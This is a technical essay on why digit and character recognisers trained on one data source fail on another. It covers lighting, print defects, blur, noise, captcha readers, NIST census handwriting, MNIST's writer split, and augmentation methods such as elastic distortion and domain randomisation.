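When a shadow falls across the right side of a photographed page, the paper might have a brightness of 1.0 on the left and 0.3 on the right. Ink that reflects 40% as much light as the paper then has a brightness of 0.40 on the left and 0.12 on the right. The ink on the left is brighter than the paper on the right, so no single threshold can separate ink from paper. Dividing each pixel by the brightness of the paper around it makes ink 0.4 and paper 1 everywhere. This works as long as the light changes gradually compared with the width of a stroke, but the sharp edge of a shadow can still look like a stroke.

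Without this correction, a grey background changes the response of every filter whose weights don't add up to zero. If a 5 by 5 filter has an average weight of 0.05, a background of 0.3 instead of 0 adds 25 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.375 to its weighted sum at every position. The network in the table still read 97.3% of the digits correctly after a uniform rise in brightness, but it did less well with fog, which is uneven.

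Mu and Gilmer also tested three networks that had been trained to withstand small changes chosen to fool them, and these did far worse. They read at least 98% of clean digits but only 10% to 45% of brightened ones. Earlier researchers had found that one of the three in effect rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of about 0.5. This rounding removes small changes, but it would also turn a background brighter than 0.5 into ink.

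### Stroke thickness and models of print defects

A printed stroke can become thicker or thinner when ink spreads or when a scanner converts the image to black and white. Text recognition researchers have modelled such defects since the early 1990s. Henry Baird's model imitates a scanner by blurring an ideal character, randomly varying the sensitivity of individual sensor pixels, and then applying a threshold to make each pixel black or white.

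Changing only the threshold a scanner uses to separate black from white can make digits in the same font heavy, thin or broken. For example, suppose a stroke 2 pixels wide is blurred by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. If the scanner counts everything above 50% ink as black, the stroke comes out about 1.9 pixels wide. At a threshold of 16%, it is about 4 pixels wide. At 70% it disappears, because the blurred stroke is nowhere darker than 68%.

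Tapas Kanungo and colleagues modelled the result instead of the scanner. In their model, each pixel of a black-and-white character flips with a probability that depends on its distance $d$ from the edge of a stroke:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \alpha_0 e^{-\alpha d^2} + \eta$$

Ink and paper pixels have separate values of $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha$, and $\eta$ is a small chance that a pixel flips regardless of its position. With $\alpha_0 = \alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, a pixel at distance 1 flips 37% of the time and a pixel at distance 2 only 2%. The damage is therefore concentrated along the edges, as in photocopies. A final smoothing step joins neighbouring specks. *OmniPrint*, by Sun, Tu and Guyon, reviews later models, which added ageing ink, folds, tears and the curve of a page near a book's spine.

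Stroke thickness changes the response of a fully connected unit. If the unit has equal positive weights across the whole area, a stroke twice as wide adds twice as much to its input. In a convolutional network, a small filter may no longer cover both edges of a wider stroke. MNIST-C doesn't test thickness on its own. Its closest test replaces each stroke with its outline, which lowered accuracy to 67.2%, but this is a much larger change than heavy or light printing.

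Scaling the digit to a standard size doesn't correct stroke thickness, because the strokes scale with the digit. A program can thin all strokes to a standard width if the digit's structure is intact. If spreading ink has closed the gap in a 3, thinning may produce a neat 8.

### Blur

Blur can also close gaps. For example, a row of pixels that crosses two strokes, each 2 pixels wide, with a 1-pixel gap between them, might have the values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours gives 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3. The gap now has the same value as the strokes, so no threshold applied to this row can bring it back. Sharpening can restore some edges if the form of the blur is known, but it also amplifies noise.

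Rendered digits also have grey pixels along their edges, because the program smooths the digits when it shrinks them. But these edges are narrow and much the same on every digit. A wider edge reduces the difference between neighbouring pixels, which weakens the response of any filter that relies on that difference.

Convolution doesn't necessarily help with blur. Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, trained several networks on clean MNIST and tested them on 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. A ResNet-18 misread 0.9% of clean digits, compared with 1.9% for a fully connected network with 500 hidden units. Zhang measured how many extra errors each kind of damage caused, as a percentage of the extra errors made by AlexNet, an older convolutional network:

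| Damage | ResNet-18 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Out of focus | 114% | 56% |
| Motion blur | 123% | 72% |
| Zoom blur | 132% | 20% |
| Coarse pixels | 118% | 6% |
| JPEG compression | 127% | 5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56% | 41% |

One possible reason is that blur leaves most of the ink in roughly the same place, so a weighted sum over a whole stroke changes little, while responses to sharp local edges weaken. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution, because the ResNet-18 first enlarged the images and AlexNet used filters learned from photographs. Still, the network that scored best on clean digits did not score best on blurred ones.

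### Noise, and training on the wrong kind of damage

If a sensor adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel, the noise in a filter's weighted sum has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

A filter can detect a vertical edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, with weights of 1 and −1, or by comparing ten pixels on the left with ten on the right, with weights of 0.1 and −0.1. Both filters output 1 on a long, sharp edge, but if each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the output noise is $1.41\sigma$ for the first filter and $0.45\sigma$ for the second. Training on noisy images favours the second filter because the first then causes more errors, but training on clean images does little to favour it.

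Training with one kind of noise doesn't always help with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested this on photographs in 16 classes. They trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, its accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing. They then trained networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was between 11% and 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. The first network may have learned to ignore extreme pixels and rely on the rest, which doesn't work when every pixel is slightly wrong.

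In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) dispute that noise training fails in general, noting that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. They fine-tuned a trained network on photographs, half of them clean and half with Gaussian noise of a carefully chosen strength. Its accuracy on blur, weather and other damage besides noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so mild noise can help modestly with other defects. On MNIST-C, Rusak and colleagues reached 92.4%, slightly above the 91.2% that Mu and Gilmer's network achieved with clean training, though the two networks had different designs.

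Mu and Gilmer tried a much wider mixture. They trained their network further on 30 of 31 kinds of damage, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each kind. Average accuracy on the omitted kind rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, but individual results varied widely. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.4% on moved digits and from 91.8% to 96.1% on digits with a zigzag. The training images included digits with other lines drawn across them, which probably helped with the zigzag. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.4% on resized digits and from 91.5% to 75.4% on digits with an inverted stripe, even though the training images included fully inverted digits. Adding variety is most dependable when the training images include the defect that will occur.

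### Backgrounds and neighbouring marks

A line on a form, a stain or part of the next digit adds ink that resembles a stroke. A small filter can respond identically to a piece of a ruled line and a piece of a 7, so later layers have to separate the digit's strokes from the other marks, which clean digits never require. Mu and Gilmer's network correctly classified 98.1% of digits with a dotted line across them but only 91.8% of those with a zigzag.

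Such marks can also cause normalisation to misplace or shrink the digit. Suppose the digit's pixel values add up to 100, and a speck with a total of 10 lies 14 pixels from the digit's centre. The centre of mass moves by 14 × 10/110, or about 1.3 pixels, and centring shifts the digit out of place by the same amount. The effect on size can be larger. If a line below a 20-pixel digit extends the detected area to 30 pixels, scaling that area to fit MNIST's box shrinks the digit to about 13 pixels. A program therefore has to find and remove the extra mark before it normalises the image. When the mark touches the digit, removal is unreliable, so the network needs training images with similar marks.

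### Captcha readers that failed on real captchas

A captcha is distorted text that a website shows to check that a visitor is human. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, wrote programs that imitate seven captcha styles. Each program picks the letters, their spacing, the distortions and the noise at random within set ranges, then draws the image. A convolutional network turns the image into a list of features, and a recurrent network uses these to output the letters one after another. The programs could always draw new images, so training never had to repeat one.

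On new synthetic images, the readers recognised between 91.0% and 99.9% of captchas, depending on the style. Le and colleagues also collected and labelled 500 real captchas from Wikipedia and 500 from Facebook. The readers for these two styles had recognised 93.6% and 91.0% of the synthetic captchas, but they recognised practically none of the real ones.

To find out why, the researchers made barely visible changes to the synthetic Wikipedia images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, reduced recognition from 93.6% to 24.0%. Changing the spacing between letters by one pixel reduced it to 65.2%.

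These scores probably count a captcha as recognised only if every letter is right, so they may overstate the failure. The Wikipedia examples have ten letters. If errors on different letters are independent, 24.0% on whole captchas corresponds to 87% on single letters, and a model that gets half the letters right recognises only one captcha in a thousand. A single-digit classifier with the same weakness would therefore score higher.

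Le and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between their generator and the real one. They show that training on synthetic images minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_S}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(y \mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the text and its drawing settings, $p_S$ describes what the generator produces, and $q_\theta$ is the network's prediction. KL measures how far the prediction is from the correct probabilities under the generator. An image the generator never draws has no weight in this average, even if a person can hardly tell it from one the generator does draw.

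They illustrated this with a small network that learned to infer a hidden position from a noisy measurement. Its estimates became worse as they moved the real data further from the centre of the training data. They concluded that a generator whose output varies more than the real data is safer than one whose output varies little and is centred slightly away from the real data.

So they added elastic distortion to their generator, the smooth random warping that Prabhu and colleagues later applied to Indian digits. The new models could handle the faint noise and altered spacing, and they recognised 81% of the real Wikipedia captchas and 42% of the Facebook ones without any real captchas in training. The improvement supports the diagnosis, although the experiment doesn't show which real differences caused the original failure. Thresholding the images might have removed the faint noise without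 retraining, but it could not have corrected the spacing. The remaining errors on Facebook captchas suggest that the wider generator still didn't cover some differences, perhaps small ones in the fonts.

### Comparing rendered and real text inside a network

In *DeepFont*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2015) looked inside the network for the differences that matter. Their task was to identify which of 2,383 fonts a piece of text used. They trained on over two million rendered images and tested on 4,384 labelled real ones, most of them from forums where people ask experts to identify a font.

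They took one real image and rendered the same words in four ways: with no distortion, with general distortions (noise, blur, tilt and shading), with letter spacing and proportions matched to the real image, and with both sets of changes. They ran the images through the same trained network and measured, layer by layer, how much its responses to each rendered version differed from its responses to the real image. The changes narrowed the gap considerably, especially those to spacing and proportions. This was a single example, so they also ran a larger test.

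For that test, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs an image poorly if it has not learned the image's features. The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the image's total energy, the sum of its squared pixel values.

| Training images | Error on undistorted rendered text | Error on real text |
|---|---|---|
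| Rendered text, undistorted | 3.5% | 31.3% |
| Rendered text with noise, blur, tilt and shading | 2.2% | 19.3% |
| The same, with varied spacing and proportions | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| Real text | 5.7% | 10.9% |

The autoencoder trained on real text still had an error of 10.9% on the same test data, so about 20 of the 31.3 percentage points come from training on clean rendered text instead. The general distortions removed 12 of those 20 points, and varied spacing and proportions removed another 4.

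Spacing and proportions mattered more for identifying the font. A network trained with only the general distortions chose the wrong font for 1.0% of rendered images and 57.5% of real ones. Adding varied spacing and proportions raised the error on rendered images to 7.4% but lowered the error on real ones to 33.3%. (This description of the training images follows the paper's text, but its results table lists the same images for both networks.) Also using unlabelled real text to train the first two layers lowered the error on real images to 28.6%.

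Wang and colleagues note that designers often stretch text or change its spacing to fit a layout. In plain rendered text, each font has fixed proportions and spacing, so a network can use them as a shortcut for identifying the font. Rendered digits offer a similar shortcut, because each digit's ratio of width to height is constant within a font, and MNIST's normalisation preserves that ratio. The shortcut probably affects digit recognition less than font recognition, because a 3 differs from an 8 far more than one light typeface differs from another.

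## Why handwriting from one group of writers does not prepare a network for another

Networks trained on one collection of handwriting often misread another, sometimes about as badly as networks trained on fonts. This happens even though scanned handwriting, unlike clean synthetic digits, varies between writers and shows the effects of scanning. Real handwriting, like synthetic images, can therefore lack features that the target data contain.

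### The census test of 1992

In the early 1990s, the US Census Bureau wanted to find out whether computers could read handwritten forms, so it and NIST organised a test for companies and research groups. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the test. For training, NIST sent out labelled characters from forms that 2,100 Census field workers had filled in, a set it named Special Database 3 (SD-3). The test characters came from similar forms that 500 high school students filled in during class. NIST named this set Test Data 1 (TD-1), and other sources call it SD-7.

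Twenty-six organisations submitted results from more than 45 systems. About half of the systems misread fewer than 5% of the students' digits, and the error rates ranged from 1.6% to 20.7%. A person who classified 10,000 of these digits, at about two per second, got 1.57% wrong, so few of the digits were illegible.

Many participants had expected to do better. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that competitors had error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training set. But Census workers had written those digits too, so the error rates did not measure how well a system would read students' handwriting.

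Participants could use other training data, and systems trained only on SD-3 generally did worse than those trained on more or different digits. Kodak submitted two systems that were identical except that one was trained on extra images of sevens with a crossbar, which the students wrote far more often. The extra images reduced the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%, or nearly 400 fewer errors on the 58,646 test digits. If all ten digits were equally common, that would equal about one in every fifteen sevens.

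In a later review, *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) note that the more accurate systems tended to make the same errors. They conclude that such methods match the best published results if the training and test sets are similar enough.

### Differences between the two groups

After the test, NIST compared the two sets using a single classifier. The classifier reduced each 1,024-pixel image to 48 numbers, its measurements along the 48 directions in which the digits varied most. It compared these numbers with those of every training digit and gave the closest digits the most weight. NIST trained it on digits from 450 writers in one group, then tested it on digits from other writers in that group and from writers in the other group.

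| Training digits | Error rate on Census workers' digits | Error rate on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The classifier trained on Census workers' digits made four times as many errors on students' digits as on those of other Census workers, while the one trained on students' digits did about equally well on both groups. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the students' digits were more varied and included most of the shapes that Census workers wrote. Even so, the classifier trained on students' digits made twice as many errors on Census workers' digits as the one trained on other Census workers.

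The pixel values support this conclusion. NIST coded ink and paper as 1 and −1 and added up the variances of all the pixels, which gave 575.5 for the Census workers and 636.8 for the students. For two images $u$ and $u'$ drawn at random from the same set, the average squared distance is twice this total:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u - u' \rVert^2 = 2\sum_{k=1}^{1024} \mathrm{Var}(u_k)$$

Each pixel that differs adds 4 to the squared distance, so two random Census digits differ in about 288 of the 1,024 pixels, and two random student digits in about 318. The students' digits also varied in more directions, with 70 needed to account for 75% of the variation, compared with 43 for the Census workers' digits. The classifier's 48 numbers therefore left out more of the variation in the students' digits, and another classifier might have found a smaller difference between the groups.

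The results for capital letters were different. Training on Census workers' letters gave error rates of 14.2% on Census workers and 19.4% on students, while training on students' letters gave 16.5% on students and 19.3% on Census workers. For letters too, error on each group was lower after training on that group's own writing. But the Census workers' letters had the larger variance, and neither set covered the other, so the students' writing was not simply a more varied version of the Census workers'.

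### Writers or segmentation

The sets also differed in how NIST cut written numbers into separate digits. It had used an older segmentation program on the Census forms and a newer one on the students' forms. Each batch of 500 forms should have contained 65,000 digits. The final sets had 53,449 digits from 500 Census workers (82%) and 58,646 from the students (90%). The older program failed mainly on digits that touched or overlapped, so it may have removed many of the hardest digits from the Census set. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore say they have not proved that the difference between the writers caused the higher error rate.

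A rough calculation suggests that the missing digits are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the students wrote exactly like the Census workers, the only difference would be about 5,200 difficult digits that the newer program kept and the older one would have lost. The classifier trained on Census workers misread about 3,990 student digits. At its usual error rate of 1.7%, it would have made about 910 of those errors on the ordinary digits. The other 3,080 would have to be among the 5,200 difficult ones, an error rate of 59%. Kodak's result also suggests that the writers differed, since a crossbar on a 7 is a writing habit.

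### How MNIST mixed the groups

The mismatch was a practical problem for LeCun and colleagues because they adjusted the complexity of their classifiers to suit the training data, which works only if the training digits resemble the test digits. They had abandoned an earlier collection because it was too easy. Twelve friends had written its 1,200 digits, each in a box as instructed, and several classifiers soon read over 99% of the test digits correctly.

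To make MNIST, they put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, nearly 30,000 digits each. They then added digits by Census workers until each set had 60,000, though they used only 10,000 of the test digits. The two sets have different writers, but in both, about half the digits come from students and half from Census workers. A network's error rate on MNIST therefore estimates how well it reads digits by new writers from these two groups, and is not affected by the shift that troubled the competitors in 1992.

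MNIST's files don't identify the writers. Yadav and Bottou recovered this information by matching each digit to its original in NIST's collection, and published the result as QMNIST. They found that students wrote the first 5,001 test digits and that only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error. Yadav and Bottou's network misread 0.82% of the test digits. If students wrote nearly all of those, its error rate on the students' digits was about 1.6%.

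### Three collections in the same format

*On the Brittleness of Handwritten Digit Recognition Models* (Seewald, 2012) tested whether networks could transfer between MNIST, the USPS zip-code digits and a smaller collection called DIGITS. Students in one of Seewald's courses wrote the DIGITS samples in a regular grid. The training set has 1,893 digits by 19 students, and the test set has 1,796 digits by other students. Seewald converted USPS and DIGITS to MNIST's format and matched the distribution of grey values.

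Seewald then trained a convolutional network on each collection, mostly with elastically distorted copies of the digits, and tested it on all three. The table gives the error rates.

| Training set | Training digits | MNIST | USPS | DIGITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.74% | 3.48% | 8.24% |
| USPS | 7,291 | 4.25% | 3.08% | 27.56% |
| DIGITS | 1,893 | 21.43% | 30.0% | 5.73% |

Seewald compares each network's error rate on other collections with its error rate on its own. The MNIST network's error rate was nearly five times as high on USPS as on MNIST. Some of that increase occurred because the USPS test digits are harder to read, and even the network trained on USPS misread 3.08% of them. Training on MNIST instead of USPS raised the error rate on these digits by only 0.4 percentage points, although MNIST's much larger training set may have helped.

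Damage to the USPS digits probably explains much of the rest. In LeCun and colleagues' version of the zip-code digits, which has the same number of test images, faulty segmentation had spoiled about 2% of the test digits. One image showed only the vertical part of a 7, so it looked like a mislabelled 1. LeCun and colleagues had removed the worst cases from the training set but not the test set. Seewald's figures fit this explanation, since they imply that the MNIST network misread only about 1.2% of USPS's training digits. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also notes that people can't recognise some USPS digits.

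*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) still includes USPS and MNIST among its benchmarks, and lists slant, stroke thickness and shape as differences between them. Those differences are real, but an error rate on USPS can't show their effect unless it is compared with the error rate of a network trained on USPS.

The results on DIGITS are much stronger evidence of a shift. The network trained on USPS misread 27.56% of the DIGITS test set, even though USPS is also real handwriting. The network trained on DIGITS misread 5.73% of the same test set, with about a quarter as many training images.

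Seewald also tested the DIGITS-trained network on MNIST, where it misread 21.43% of the digits. Networks trained on fonts with ordinary augmentation, by Maton and colleagues and by Jin and Rinard, misread about 13% to 18%, if the corrected column names are right. The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differed, so the exact order may not mean much. But training on about 1,900 real digits from 19 people apparently prepared a network for MNIST no better than training on fonts did.

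### Processing and writing habits

Seewald suggests that the collections may still differ in undocumented processing steps, or that the classifiers may have learned peculiarities of the collection they were trained on, as they can learn shortcuts in a set of fonts.

Some of Seewald's informal tests show how much the processing can matter. Matching the grey values of DIGITS to MNIST's reduced the MNIST network's errors by almost a third, although the digits then looked less like MNIST's. The digits' ratio of width to height also differed from MNIST's by 12.5%, but also correcting this raised the error rate almost to its original level. Making one property of the images more like MNIST's therefore doesn't always help, perhaps because other properties change with it.

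Writing habits may also have contributed. Seewald worked in Vienna, and if the students learned to write in Austria, many would have used the long upstroke on the 1 and the crossbar on the 7. These shapes are probably rarer on American mail than in the writing of the high school students in MNIST, which might partly explain why the USPS network did so much worse than the MNIST network. Seewald doesn't report errors by digit, so this is only a guess.

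### The training sample and the choice of classifier

A larger network doesn't make up for digit shapes missing from its training data. At the end of the 1980s, Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, trained networks of different sizes on up to 35,200 digits from real bank cheques. Networks with 18,560 and 142,103 parameters had similar accuracy on new digits. A network that shared weights across positions and had only 4,857 parameters did about as well, and slightly better when there were few training digits. The best networks misread about 4% of the test digits, compared with 3.4% for a person looking at the same images.

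Martin and Pittman concluded that developers should spend limited resources on a large, representative training set rather than on network design. Their experiment supports using a large set, but it doesn't test whether the set has to be representative, because the training and test digits came from the same collection of cheques.

Seewald pooled equal numbers of digits from two of three collections (MNIST, USPS and DIGITS) and tested the network on all three. Trained on about 14,600 digits from MNIST and USPS, the network misread 11.85% of DIGITS. Trained on about 3,800 digits, half from MNIST and half from DIGITS, it misread 4.00%. It made about a third as many errors with a quarter as many training images because some of those images came from the collection being tested. Pooling still helped when that collection was missing, since the network trained on USPS alone had misread 27.56%.

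The choice of classifier also matters, and the one that does better on one collection may do worse on another. Seewald compared two other classifiers trained on MNIST's pixels. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, misread 1.27% of MNIST and 11.56% of USPS. The second classifier matched each digit to the most similar training digit, allowing for small distortions. It misread slightly more of MNIST, 1.51%, but only 5.63% of USPS. Allowing for distortions may have helped because the differences between the two collections' handwriting resemble those distortions.

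In *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition*, Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues found an even larger reversal on digits from Italian tax forms. The company A2iA had collected the forms, many of them faxed or badly scanned. Some of the identification codes on the forms were printed rather than handwritten. The researchers cut each code into 16 equal pieces, which often included parts of the form's printed lines. They trained three classifiers separately on MNIST and on the tax forms, and tested each trained version on digits from the same source.

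| Classifier | MNIST | Tax forms, 60,000 training digits | Tax forms, 240,257 training digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.88% | 2.27% | 1.14% |
| Support vector machine | 1.43% | 9.67% | 5.12% |
| Closest training digits, allowing for distortion | 0.86% | 11.57% | Not tested |

The classifier with the lowest error rate on MNIST had the highest on the tax forms. It may have matched images partly by the remains of printed lines, while the convolutional network could learn to give those lines less weight. These error rates show that MNIST's clean digits can hide large differences between classifiers, even when the training data match the task. They don't measure a failure to transfer, because every classifier had trained on tax forms.

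### Newer collections and writer records

Researchers can now also run such tests on ARDIS, which includes 7,600 digits from Swedish church records in MNIST's format. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) pairs it with MNIST as an example of a natural shift. Priests wrote the ARDIS digits between 1895 and 1970, so the period, ink, paper and writers all differ from MNIST's. Researchers can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of these differences caused it.

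Beaulac and Rosenthal (2020), in *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics*, kept most of these conditions the same. They gave 97 people the same kind of pen and form, asked each for 14 copies of every digit, and scanned the pages with the same settings. They also recorded each person's age, handedness, education and language of primary schooling. Training a network on digits from people schooled in French and testing it on digits from people schooled in English, for example, would avoid the segmentation problem in NIST's comparison. However, the groups are small (75 and 16 people), and the researchers did not select the writers at random.

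QMNIST's records cover far more people, with 402,953 digits by 3,579 writers. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, used them to assemble zip codes, cheque amounts and times of day in which all the digits come from one person. A convolutional network trained on MNIST misread 0.83% of single test digits and got at least one digit wrong in 2.99% of the five-digit zip codes. If errors were independent and equally likely on every digit, the expected figure would be

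$$1 - (1 - 0.0083)^5 \approx 4.1\%$$

Wagstaff found a similar difference with another classifier and attributes it partly to digit frequencies, which differ between zip codes and MNIST. The mix of writers probably contributed too. Students wrote half of MNIST's test digits, but Wagstaff's method of choosing writers gives them only about one zip code in seven. Errors may also cluster in zip codes written by people whose handwriting is hard to read, which would leave more of the other zip codes without errors.

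Wagstaff notes that nobody has yet used these records to find out which writers, or which of NIST's collection rounds, are hardest to read. The records could also help a classifier adapt to one person's writing. In one of Wagstaff's examples, the last digit of a zip code could be a 5 or a 9, but the writer's clear 9 earlier in the number looks different enough to suggest a 5.

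## How varied rendering and augmentation narrow the gap

Someone with no target digits, labelled or unlabelled, can still change the training images. Helali and colleagues nearly halved their error rate on bank cheques by rotating and stretching the fonts. Other options include adding noise, bending strokes and varying backgrounds. These changes address different causes of error, so one may help where another does nothing.

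### Random noise on the pixels

The effect of noise is easiest to calculate for a linear model with squared error. The model outputs $w \cdot x$ for an image $x$ and should output $t$. During training, a program adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance $s$ to every pixel. If $\xi$ is the list of these random numbers, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x-t)^2 + \tfrac{s}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

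The last term appears because $w \cdot \xi$ has mean zero and variance $s\lVert w\rVert^2$. This term is the same penalty as weight decay with $\lambda = s$, so noise shrinks the weights on pixels that are blank in every rendered digit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, $s$ is 0.01, which shrinks these weights 20 times as fast as the earlier weight decay of 0.0005. If the program clips the noisy pixels to the valid range, the noise on blank pixels no longer averages zero and the formula is only approximate.

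Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. For outputs $y_k$ and small noise, the penalty is

$$\frac{s}{2}\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

averaged over the training images. Noise therefore favours networks whose outputs change little when a pixel changes. The derivation assumes a large training set and a network flexible enough to fit the average target for each input. Under those conditions, a further term with second derivatives vanishes at the minimum.

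For cross-entropy loss, Bishop divides each squared slope by $y_k(1-y_k)$. If a logistic function produces the output, this equals the squared slope of the logit multiplied by $y_k(1-y_k)$, which is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. A network trained on clean digits soon becomes confident, so the same noise then shrinks the leftover weights about 25 times more slowly than at the start.

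Like weight decay, noise doesn't teach the network new shapes, such as the vertical bar shifted by two pixels. Noise could produce the shifted bar only if 40 pixels each rose by ten standard deviations while another 40 each fell by as much.

### Distortions that move the ink

To create new shapes, a program has to move neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) describes a general way to do this. For each pixel $(x, y)$ of the new image, the program chooses a displacement $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ and copies the grey value at $(x+\Delta x,\ y+\Delta y)$ in the original.

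That location usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates its value from the four pixels around it. In the paper's example, the location is three quarters of the way across and halfway down the square formed by those pixels, which have values 3 and 7 on top and 5 and 9 below. Interpolating across gives 6 on the top edge and 8 on the bottom edge, and the value halfway between those is 7.

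An affine distortion uses displacements that are linear in the coordinates:

$$\Delta x = ax + by + c, \qquad \Delta y = dx + ey + f$$

The constants $c$ and $f$ shift the digit, $a$ and $e$ stretch or shrink it, and $b$ and $d$ slant it. Setting $b$ to 0.2 and the other constants to zero makes a vertical bar lean by about 11 degrees, like the slanted bar in the earlier example. Training on such bars lets a fully connected network learn weights at the new positions.

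Affine distortions keep straight lines straight, but elastic distortion, which Prabhu and colleagues used on Indian digits, bends them. The program draws each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements at random between −1 and 1, then smooths them with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation $\sigma$. It rescales the smoothed displacements to a standard size and multiplies them by a constant $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the distortion.

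If $\sigma$ is very small, neighbouring pixels move independently and the strokes break up. If it is very large, all the pixels move together and the digit just shifts. Values in between make the strokes wobble, which Simard and colleagues suggest imitates small uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles. They got their best results on 29 by 29 pixel images with $\sigma = 4$ and $\alpha = 34$, which displaces each point by a little over one pixel in each direction. But in an illustration they describe $\sigma = 8$ as typical of a hand and $\sigma = 4$ as too variable, so the most realistic distortion may not be the most useful.

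"Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis" reports results for networks trained on 50,000 MNIST digits, with another 10,000 used to choose settings. A fully connected network with 800 hidden units misread 1.6% of the test digits when trained without distortion, 1.1% with affine distortion and 0.7% with elastic distortion. A convolutional network misread 0.6% with affine distortion and 0.4% with elastic distortion. The training and test digits were the same kind of handwriting, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from fonts. But the results suggest that even 50,000 real digits leave out shapes that distortion can supply.

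Every distorted copy keeps its original label, so the distortion must not turn the digit into another one. A 6 turned 90 degrees clockwise can look the same as a 9 turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so a program that allows both rotations will give one shape two labels. Strong elastic distortion can also make an open 4 resemble a 9 by closing its top. Displacement cannot add a crossbar to a plain 7.

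Training on one distortion can also make a network worse at another. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, trained a network on MNIST digits rotated 45 degrees clockwise and then trained it further on digits at a different angle. After the second round, accuracy on the first set was 98.5% when the two angles differed by 10 degrees, 79.7% when they differed by 40 degrees, and 25.2% when they differed by 90 degrees. Ordinary augmentation mixes the angles throughout training, which should make this forgetting much milder.

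### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means rendering synthetic data with deliberately wide variation, even beyond what is realistic. For digits, a program might randomly choose the font, stroke thickness, slant, position, ink and paper brightness, background, blur and noise for each image. The technique is common in robotics, where researchers hope the network will treat the real world as one more random rendering (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*).

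Varying the synthetic digits widely extends the range the training data covers, so a real digit is more likely to fall within it. It also weakens shortcuts. Suppose that in one font a 1 has 40 inked pixels and an 8 has 100, so the amount of ink is enough to tell them apart. If the program multiplies the stroke thickness by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.5, a 1 has roughly 20 to 100 inked pixels and an 8 has 50 to 250. Between about 50 and 100 pixels, the digit could be either one, so the network has to use something other than the amount of ink.

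Varied rendering works only if the program chooses the settings independently of the digit. Even then, a small training set can contain accidental patterns. With 1,000 digit shapes and 1,000 backgrounds, 1,000 images are enough to show each shape and each background once, but showing every combination takes a million. If most of the images with a certain background happen to contain a 3, the network can learn to predict 3 from that background.

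### One font image per digit

Jin and Rinard designed their training method to remove such accidental patterns. They divide an image into an object, such as the digit, and a context, such as the background. The object alone determines the label. A classifier is context-agnostic if changing the context never changes its prediction.

Their theorem relates the classifier's error to the effect of the context, for two classes labelled −1 and 1. Let $h(o,c)$ be the answer for object $o$ in context $c$, and $\bar{o}$ the average answer for that object over all contexts. The context bias, averaged over objects and contexts, is

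$$K = \mathbb{E}_{o,c}\big[\,1 - h(o,c)\,\bar{o}\,\big]$$

Suppose the classifier is right about an object in a share $q$ of contexts. Its average answer is then $2q-1$ times the correct label, and the object's contribution to $K$ is $1-(2q-1)^2 = 4q(1-q)$. The loss in the theorem is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the object's risk $R$ is $2(1-q)$. For $q = 0.9$, the bias is 0.36 and the risk is 0.2. In general, the theorem gives

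$$\frac{K}{2} \le R \le \frac{K}{2-\alpha}$$

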